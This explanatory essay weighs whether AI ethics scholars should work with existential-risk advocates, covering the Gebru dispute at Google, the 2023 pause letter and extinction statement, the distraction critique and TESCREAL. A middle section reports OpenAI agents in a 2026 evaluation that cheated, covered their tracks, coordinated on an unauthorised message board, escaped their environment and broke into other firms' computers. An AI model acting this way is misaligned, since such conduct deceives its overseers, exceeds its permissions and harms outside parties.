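# Whether AI Ethics Scholars Accept Alliances with Existential-Risk Advocates

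## The two communities and what an alliance between them would mean

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy about the harm artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics study the harms of systems already in use, especially discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. People in AI safety try to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. Many of them, though not all, took up the work because they think advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

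Members of both fields want governments to restrain AI companies, yet they seldom campaign together. Several well-known ethics scholars, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the philosopher Émile Torres, reject the existential-risk movement outright. Others argue for working with it. Some of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether AI could end humanity, whether the movement that warns of this deserves trust, and whether to join its members in backing a particular law. A scholar who thinks AI could not end humanity and who distrusts the movement can still support a law alongside its members.

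### Where the two fields came from

AI ethics has its roots in applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates its rise from the mid-2010s, when organisations put algorithmic systems to work on real people and the harms became visible. Gebru's early reputation rests on a 2018 study of such harms, in which she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph failed far more often on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men.

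AI safety, in the sense used here, began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if people built a machine much more intelligent than themselves and gave it the wrong goal. In 2016 Dario Amodei and others turned this worry into a technical programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of the five problems it described was "reward hacking", where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted.

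The two groups tend to look for different causes when a system fails. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety researchers look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for historical inequities that the system encodes and spreads. If a hiring program ranks women low, a safety researcher might ask why the training objective rewarded copying old decisions. An ethics researcher would also ask who made those decisions, why the employer is allowed to use the program at all, and where a rejected applicant can appeal.

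The two fields also differ in their funding. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, is a major funder of AI safety, and Roytburg and Miller say it has heavily influenced the field's direction. (Gebru and Torres attack its ideas, along with those of six related movements, under the acronym TESCREAL.) Ethics researchers have relied more on universities, public grants and technology companies. In December 2020 Gebru told MIT Technology Review that researchers needed more choices than corporations or DARPA, the research agency of the US military. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also employ safety researchers, so some researchers in both fields depend on industry.

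The labels for the two communities are rough. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier failing because some of its training data is mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which included work on whether an AI system would let people correct it. Their method favoured this result to some degree, because they searched academic databases for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and left out online forums such as LessWrong, where existential-risk advocates do much of their arguing. Still, a person can spend a career on AI safety without writing about extinction. Bo and colleagues found the two labels too narrow for their survey of 93 researchers, so they asked people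 instead whether their work was technical, sociotechnical, normative or about governance.

### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart the two communities are. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were large meetings on AI, machine learning and language processing, and three were smaller ones devoted to ethics or to secure and trustworthy systems. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept the papers that matched at least one, and had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard off-topic papers, which left 6,442. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. The two pure groups were almost equal, at 2,874 and 2,959 papers, and only 609 papers were mixed.

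They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. By their count, 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category. Random pairing between two groups of roughly these sizes would give about half, so chance doesn't explain the separation.

The 83.1% figure also seems to cover only the half of the network whose papers matched keywords from just one list. Roytburg and Miller classed the other 51% of authors as mixed because those authors' papers matched keywords from both lists. They report separately that 73.5% of safety authors' links are to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are to other ethics authors. These two percentages are exactly consistent with the 83.1% if one leaves out every link that involves a mixed author.

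The keywords are a weak point. "Explainability" and "AI transparency" are on the safety list, while "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper about explaining a loan refusal to the borrower could be classified as safety, ethics, or both. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that different lists would give different numbers. They also left out journals and preprints.

Roytburg and Miller also find that a small group of researchers connects the two fields. In their abstract, they write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the table behind this figure ranks authors, not papers. It shows that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers run through the best-connected 5% of authors. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the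 concentration therefore arises because a few researchers write with many others, and the divide between the fields adds less than two percentage points.

The stronger evidence is the number of links between safety and ethics authors. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But pairs of ethics authors are connected within five links even less often, at 15.0%, so ethics researchers are scattered among themselves as well as distant from safety researchers.

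Co-authorship does not measure hostility. People in neighbouring fields often write separately because they attend different conferences, belong to different departments and use different methods. They can still study the same things, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports several research problems common to both literatures. Evidence of hostility has to come from what particular people did and wrote, and for several of the leading ethics scholars that history starts at Google.

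### The dispute at Google

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team, which Mitchell had set up. With Bender and others they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the kind of program that later powered ChatGPT. A "stochastic parrot" strings words together by probability without understanding what they mean. The paper warned of racial, gender and Western bias in the models and of the carbon emissions from the computing they require. *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* (Schwab, 2021) pointed out that Google was using such models on almost every English-language query.

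Google's managers wanted the authors to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page answer to the objections, and that a vice-president replied by asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the names. Her employment ended on 2 December. She says that Google fired her. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Google has insisted that she resigned. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a protest petition.

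Mitchell was also a co-author of the disputed paper, according to Capacity Media's *Questions raised as Google fires ethical AI team founder*. After Gebru left, Mitchell used software to search company emails for examples of discrimination against her colleague. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell had blamed racism and sexism at the company for what happened to Gebru, and her union had voiced concern about retaliation when Google first suspended Mitchell's access. Days before the dismissal, Google had put its ethics teams under one executive, Marian Croak.

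Gebru no longer saw how anyone could expect technology companies to regulate themselves, because "they're not going to do the right thing". She wanted ethics research inside companies to continue, but she thought it needed outside oversight and legal protection for whistleblowers. Without them, researchers risked doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work, covering up problems that their employers did not intend to fix. Someone with that experience would have reason to distrust the two warnings about AI that AI executives signed in 2023.

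### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asks whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization", but it also raises propaganda and the loss of jobs. It proposes policies that many ethics scholars could have written, including independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, new regulators, and watermarks on synthetic content. Its first footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors nevertheless published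 a critical reply to the letter.

Early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Some philosophers also signed early, including Seth Lazar and Huw Price, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and that everyone else saw it only when asked to sign.

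The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May. It is one sentence long and proposes no policy. Its signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The centre, a San Francisco nonprofit, wanted to make it easier for experts to voice this fear in public, and the statement's brevity gave them little else to disagree with.

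More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of its release. Bengio was among them again, along with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic. Croak, the Google executive in charge of responsible AI, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a "historic coalition" and counted ethicists among them. Bender, by contrast, said on the day of release that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to draw attention away from their own practices (quoted in Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

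### Issue coalitions and movement alliances

One kind of alliance is an issue coalition, in which groups back the same measure but keep their own reasons, money and message. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Ministers and UN officials there urged states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross can support that treaty because of what such weapons may do to civilians, without holding an opinion on whether a superintelligent machine will escape control. The institute's partners at the forum were mainly governments and humanitarian bodies rather than AI ethics scholars, but a scholar could join such a coalition on the same terms.

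A movement alliance goes further and lasts longer, with the groups sharing organisations, funding or a public message. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a mild example. Its name includes both fields, and its annual conference brings their members together. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their survey sample there because the conference draws many technical safety researchers, unlike the established ethics conferences. Roytburg and Miller note, however, that its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Membership of a learned society also involves little commitment, much less than an alliance with a common campaign and common donors would require.

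A scholar can consistently join a coalition with existential-risk advocates while refusing an alliance with them. Testifying beside them for an audit law, as a coalition partner might, expresses agreement about audits. An ally who takes their money or signs a text they wrote also lends them a reputation, and a scholar who thinks the movement harmful may object to that most.

Even a scholar who takes existential risk seriously may not want AI safety to center on it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement in 2023. Two years later, Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar argued against making existential risk the main focus of AI safety, partly because that focus might put off people who doubt the predictions but would otherwise support safety measures.

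Neither of the 2023 texts offered ethics scholars a coalition limited to specific policies. The Center for AI Safety's statement proposed no measures, so signing it meant endorsing a claim. The Future of Life Institute's letter did propose measures, some of which appealed to ethics scholars, but signatories also had to endorse a pause and the institute's reasons for it. A scholar's refusal to sign therefore does not show how that person would respond to a bill on audits or liability that the same advocates supported.

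## The objection that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

On 31 March 2023 Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, published a reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, including provenance and watermarking systems, which help people tell real media from synthetic. They had proposed such systems themselves in 2021. They objected that the "fearmongering and AI hype" around these measures steered the discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds". Bender had already called the letter "dripping with AI hype" on Twitter, though Tech Policy Press reported that she also agreed with parts of its policy proposals.

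Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), published the reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Its summary recommends that regulators focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the harms that the four considered most pressing: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few firms, synthetic media reproducing oppression and damaging the information people rely on, and power gathering in a few hands, which worsens social inequality. The four also objected to the letter's assumption that society must adapt to whatever the companies build. They too opposed the race towards larger systems, but for their own reasons, calling it "a set of decisions driven by the profit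 motive".

AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* argues that a pause on new models would have done little about present harms. Companies had already used artists' work without paying for it, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour, so a pause would not have compensated either group. The newsletter suggests taxing AI companies to fund the arts, and it treats the pause as a feel-good measure that draws attention away from harder debates of this kind.

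The institute replied that it did care about present harms. In its published answers to questions about the letter, it listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, and damage to workers and the environment, and thanked the scholars who study them. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that citing a paper implied only that its authors would endorse the sentence citing it.

The distraction critique combines several claims that people can hold separately: that attention is limited, that fear sells AI products, that companies use fear to shape regulation, and that the feared systems are imaginary. These claims have different consequences for a scholar deciding whether to work with existential-risk advocates.

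### Whose field, and whose danger

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, said that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", as Häggström recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024).

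Journalists were soon asking about a "schism". Bender rejected the word in a July 2023 essay, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, because it implies that a single community split, and in her account there had never been one. If she is right, ethics scholars who are asked to reunite with existential-risk advocates would actually be joining a newer group with different premises. The two fields' separate origins support her account of the history, but they don't settle whether the groups should cooperate now, since many successful coalitions have brought together people who had never belonged to the same movement.

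Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, said in a Slate interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe were already at risk. She thought existential arguments imply that the public should wait to treat a risk as serious until it also threatens the most privileged people. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

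Whittaker was describing the structure of an argument. Few existential-risk advocates would say outright that harm to a minority doesn't matter, and the Future of Life Institute said that it does, but Gebru remembers hearing the argument from Elon Musk. In an interview that Duran (2026) published as *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she says she asked Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, while AI could. On that test, harm that spares some people can never take priority over extinction, however badly it hurts the rest. A scholar who accepts Whittaker's point has good reason to refuse a campaign that ranks risks in this way, but not to refuse a joint demand for, say, audits of hiring software.

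### Whether one fear crowds out another

*Nature* took up the critique in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build and control it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that a military AI race was already under way and raised the risk of catastrophic war. Their second argument was that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group on the social consequences of AI, posted the editorial's two main arguments. Amba Kak, a director of the institute, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

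Neither argument requires the risk of extinction to be zero, but Price and Connelly's reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), concentrated on whether *Nature* was entitled to dismiss the risk. Price and Connelly have both directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Huw Price had signed the pause letter. They found it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors, for example, test many healthy people with mild chest pain because missing a heart attack is so much worse than running a needless test.

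Price and Connelly then tried to estimate how safe AI would need to be. Space shuttle managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. For a technology that might threaten the species, Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. They did not say what would correspond to a flight. No scientific discussion had shown that the risk from AI was anywhere near that low, so they thought it irresponsible for the editors to call the warnings "fearmongering narratives".

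This answers the editorial's dismissive tone well, but its arguments less well. The emergency-room rule works because a false alarm does little harm. *Nature*'s editors were claiming that this alarm is harmful because it may speed up an arms race. If so, spreading it could increase the danger that Price and Connelly want to reduce. The remark about worrying over two things at once has a similar limit, because a person can do that easily but a parliamentary committee has to divide a fixed number of hearings between them.

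The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim directly on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

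Hoes and Gilardi's survey is strong evidence against the simplest form of the critique, in which frightening headlines make readers forget about discrimination or lost jobs. But respondents read only a few headlines rather than years of news coverage, and they could express two worries without having to choose between them. Legislators, editors and funders have to divide scarce time and money, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study them.

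The evidence about legislators is mostly anecdotal and mixed. The journalist Karen Hao told the news programme Democracy Now! that when senators asked Sam Altman about jobs, the environment and copyright, he turned their attention to rogue AI systems escaping from data centres. By her account, "all the senators shifted from thinking about current regulation to future regulation". But Houser (2026), writing in September in *The Other AIs*, credited a new wave of alarm with getting more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation. She pointed to a stalled bipartisan safety bill in Congress and a flurry of new action by states and cities. Her concession carries some weight because she is critical of doomsday talk and thinks it mainly benefits the industry.

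### A dispute about priorities

Some critics make a milder argument that does not assume a fixed supply of attention. On the day the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) conceded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that recent progress might have raised the chance of an AI system going rogue, but they doubted that preventing this should be a global priority. They argued that a reckless or malicious person using AI could do similar damage much earlier, and that existing systems were already causing harm that governments could reduce without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Seth Lazar had signed the pause letter two months before, so he evidently objected to the statement's priorities and not to signing a text alongside existential-risk advocates.

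Much of their case depends on timing. They assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require an advance that nobody could foresee. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped to write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, disputed this in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). They wrote that many researchers expected AI to surpass people in important cognitive skills within 5 to 20 years, which they considered short given how long it takes to build global institutions. By September 2026 Houser was reporting, with some scorn, that one safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade above ten percent. If such estimates are even roughly right, present harms remain the more certain problem but lose some of their claim to be the more urgent one.

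Brauner and Chan also argued that the two kinds of harm share causes. One is that developers cannot reliably make a system do what they intend. Brauner and Chan cited a health care algorithm that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most and used past spending as a measure of need. Because institutions had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The other is competition combined with weak accountability, which rewards companies for releasing systems before testing them enough.

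Brauner and Chan proposed four remedies: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social impact. An ethics scholar could support all four. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan think auditors could also catch a system that subverts human control. But none of the remedies would raise the wages of people who label data, or get artists paid. Those complaints were central to the *Stochastic Parrots* authors' reply, and a coalition built only on shared causes would leave them out.

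Lazar and colleagues were also open to preparing for future dangers. They wanted institutions that reduce existing risks and could deal with new ones as people learn more. They asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted godlike AI, and existential-risk advocates who want to prohibit such systems could ask the same question.

### Fear as advertising and as lobbying

A company that warns the public about its own product also tells customers and investors that the product is powerful. Bender traces this kind of promotion back to the 1950s. She told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that people have used the term "artificial intelligence" since its invention to sell the idea of "some magic do-everything technology", first to research funders and the military and now largely to venture capitalists.

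In November 2026, Gebru told Duran that AI leaders are sending what she calls a coded message. They present themselves as "the good guys" who will bring utopia if they control the machine, and say that anyone else who controls it will bring an apocalypse. She linked the recent increase in such talk to the planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic and to the defence contracts they want. But she also said the companies were using the danger as an excuse not to list their shares, so her account of their motives is hard to test because it fits whether they list or not.

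Brauner and Chan partly answered this in 2023 by pointing out that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics with no industry job. This makes it unlikely that the whole statement was a sales pitch, but the companies may still have gained from it, because a firm can profit from a warning that others give sincerely. Scholars therefore have good reason to be careful about texts that company heads sign and that repeat their claims about capability. Working with industry employees is a separate matter, and VentureBeat reports that Gebru signed a 2023 statement against AI harms that researchers from Google DeepMind also signed.

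The claim about lobbying is easier to check, because companies make their demands in public. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other firms signed voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September 2026. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that the companies marketed faulty, unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it.

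Three days before the ceremony, the law professor Zephyr Teachout had made the same charge in more detail. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she wrote that AI companies were announcing catastrophic risks while asking for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone, and federal legislation to override state laws. Lazar and colleagues had warned in 2023 about industry leaders who want to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

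This claim has the best evidence of any in the critique. Yet companies don't need fear of extinction to get weak rules. Hao says that under the Trump administration Altman changed tactics and asked the Senate for light regulation, arguing that America would otherwise lose to China. Companies could still make that argument if the talk of doom ended. The evidence is also about companies, and an advocate with no stake in them may want stricter rules than they do. A scholar worried about capture should therefore judge a bill by its provisions. She has reason to oppose one that overrides state law or replaces liability with voluntary promises, whoever supports it, but a bill that makes companies answer to independent auditors is no weaker because a supporter believes in rogue machines.

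### Whether the feared systems are imaginary

In 2023 Gebru, Bender and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors urged people not to worry about "imaginary" digital minds. Gebru and Bender have largely kept to that view. Gebru told Duran that she still has to explain to journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She considers claims about the "reasoning" of language models unsupported, because researchers extrapolate them from scores on a limited set of tests without a theory of how the system gets its answers. In May 2026, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna applied the same scepticism to Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI as an existential threat.

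The objection about test scores does not apply to what happened that July. During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, with reduced safeguards, AI agents escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the computers of at least two firms, including Hugging Face, the AI company that Mitchell joined after Google. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, explains that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation and cover their tracks. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

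OpenAI published its own account of the episode on 26 August and called it a "warning shot". Slabe reports that the company described reward hacking, unauthorised communication, agents that kept working at tasks that looked impossible, and agents that adopted one another's goals.

Systems that evade their developers' restrictions can therefore no longer be called "imaginary." These incidents don't prove that the agents had minds, or that such a system could cause human extinction. But the case for worrying doesn't depend on their having minds, since a program that pursues a test score through another company's network does damage whether or not it understands anything. AI also doesn't have to reach human level to be dangerous. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, argued in 2022 that AI already in use could worsen existential risks by influencing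 decisions about climate change and nuclear war.

The critics answer that the builders remain responsible. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, argued in 2023 that talk of machine minds misplaces agency and that accountability belongs to the people who make the systems. The events of 2026 fit this view well. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and Anthropic's test environments were open to the internet because of what the company called a misunderstanding. Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of AI, told Fortune (2026) that the past decade had seen much "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm. She wants audits that trace an AI agent's actions from beginning to end and identify who is responsible. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns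 against "decoys" in the pursuit of accountability, and directs attention to the people who fund and develop AI and to the networks of power and wealth they sustain.

Existential-risk advocates can accept all of this and still think it insufficient. Liability makes a company pay after it has done harm, and after a large enough catastrophe there would be nobody left to sue. It also deters best when a company knows how to prevent the harm, as OpenAI could have done by sealing its test environment properly. If no developer knows how to make a very capable system obey reliably, the threat of a fine won't change that, though it might deter a company from building the system.

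For harms short of catastrophe, the two sides need each other more than their quarrel suggests. Slabe proposes a new corporate crime for preventable harm by AI agents, which is close to what Gebru and Crawford want. A prosecutor would have to show how the agents escaped and what the company could have done about it, and at OpenAI, safety researchers investigated this.

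## The objection to the movement's ideas and funders

Existential-risk advocates could answer much of the distraction critique by changing their priorities, for example by campaigning for audits and artists' pay first. That would not answer another objection from Gebru and Torres, who think that the movement wants the wrong future for humanity and that its ideas and money helped start the race to build the machines it warns about.

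They made this case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an April 2024 paper in the online journal *First Monday*. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres recalls being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and cites a survey that ranked Torres sixth among the most prolific writers on existential risk.

### Seven ideologies and one race

The paper asks why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Gebru and Torres find the answer in seven overlapping sets of ideas, whose initials spell TESCREAL. The writer Ozy Brennan dislikes the label but defines its parts concisely in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, roughly as follows:

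- Transhumanism: people should develop technology that gives them much longer lives, new senses and stronger minds.
- Extropianism: people should settle space and create, or turn into, many kinds of "posthuman" being.
- Singularitarianism: people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism: almost the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better.
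- Effective altruism: reason and evidence should guide efforts to do good.
- Longtermism: improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

Gebru and Torres group the seven ideologies together partly because the later ones grew out of the earlier ones and because the same people are active in several of the communities. Bostrom, for instance, is a transhumanist who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and whose thinking shaped effective altruism. Torres says the seven also share a vision of the future, a "cosmic posthuman utopia" in which trillions of digital people live inside computer simulations. Gebru and Torres also argue that old prejudices, including racism, ableism and sexism, remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

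They trace those prejudices to eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page that introduces the paper, traces the AGI project to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres presents today's aims as more radical than those of twentieth-century eugenicists, who favoured groups within the human species, whereas the investor Peter Thiel wants technology to turn people into immortal creatures fundamentally different from anyone alive now.

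The paper also claims that hope of utopia and fear of extinction drive the same race. Torres traces the connection in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026). Early members of the movement thought superintelligence was the best route to utopia, because a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve every other problem. They then realised that it might also kill everyone. They could have tried to stop the technology altogether, much as the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 for whole fields of research, but that would have meant giving up the utopia too. So they set out to make superintelligence safe, and the field of AI safety began. On this account, people who fear AGI can end up helping to build it, alongside those who want it.

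Gebru and Torres want researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. A hospital can compare a program that reads mammograms with its radiologists, but nobody can draw up a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a website based on the paper, adds that the builders don't agree on what AGI is. Gebru and Torres's advice would rule out most of what the leading companies now sell. Defining the task also may not be enough to make a system safe. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July 2026 were taking a set test, but they were capable enough to look outside it for a good score, so the limit would have to apply to the system as well as the task.

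The paper claims that transhumanism descends from eugenics and that people who build AGI hold eugenic attitudes today. The first claim is largely true, and historians can settle it. The second needs evidence about present beliefs, and quotations from a few famous men can't show how common those attitudes are. Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

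The claim about what drives the AI race is harder to prove. Torres writes that every major company in the race emerged directly from the movement, and that the founders wanted a techno-utopia rather than profit. This describes OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic fairly well, but Meta and the Chinese companies are hard to fit into this history. Torres also accepts that profit has become a significant motive since ChatGPT's release. If so, the race could continue without the ideology that started it.

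### Why the funders matter

Gebru objects to the movement's funders as well as its ideas. In November 2026 she told Duran that the billionaires "throwing money" at AI, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, have talked about existential risk ever since they got involved. This talk reminded her of their bunkers and their fears about the end of the world. She thinks billionaires see themselves as "the vanguards of humanity" and dwell on such dangers because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them.

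The record partly supports her. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and founded his own AI company the same year. Tallinn, who helped create Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. An investor who sincerely hopes to make a dangerous company more careful is still funding it.

Effective altruism has similar ties to the industry. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, reports that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, has directed $336 million to safety research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after more than six years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to his farewell post. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres warned that the company's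 stock-market listing would bring effective altruism billions of dollars. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and it is too early to know where its employees will give their money. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

If Gebru and Torres are right, a movement alliance would strengthen the ideas and funders they oppose. A joint organisation would probably depend on the movement's donors, and a respected ethics scholar on its board would help the donors look like humanity's protectors. This would be true even if the organisation also worked against discrimination. An issue coalition in which each group funds its own work would benefit the donors very little.

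### Torres and the campaigns to stop AGI

Torres objects to the movement but, like existential-risk advocates, warns of human extinction. Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* describes a *Washington Post* article in which Torres argued that an artificial superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres lists the "out-of-control AI race" among the urgent problems for the new Congress. Gebru, by contrast, dismisses talk of machine gods. The co-authors agree about the movement but seem to disagree about how dangerous superintelligence could be.

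Torres has also publicly supported Stop AI, a group that campaigns to prevent extinction. The group wants governments to ban AGI permanently, and its proposal gives human extinction as the first reason and mass job loss as the second. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls Torres one of the group's most prominent supporters. Torres appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast and posted a photograph of themself in a "Stop AI" T-shirt. This support is less than membership but goes further than backing a single bill.

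Torres distinguishes Stop AI from the AI safety movement by their ultimate aims, and calls those of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", broadly "pro-extinctionist". Torres argues that a superintelligence that did what the movement wants would help posthumans replace our biological species, so people could go extinct whether the project failed or succeeded. A permanent ban would prevent both outcomes.

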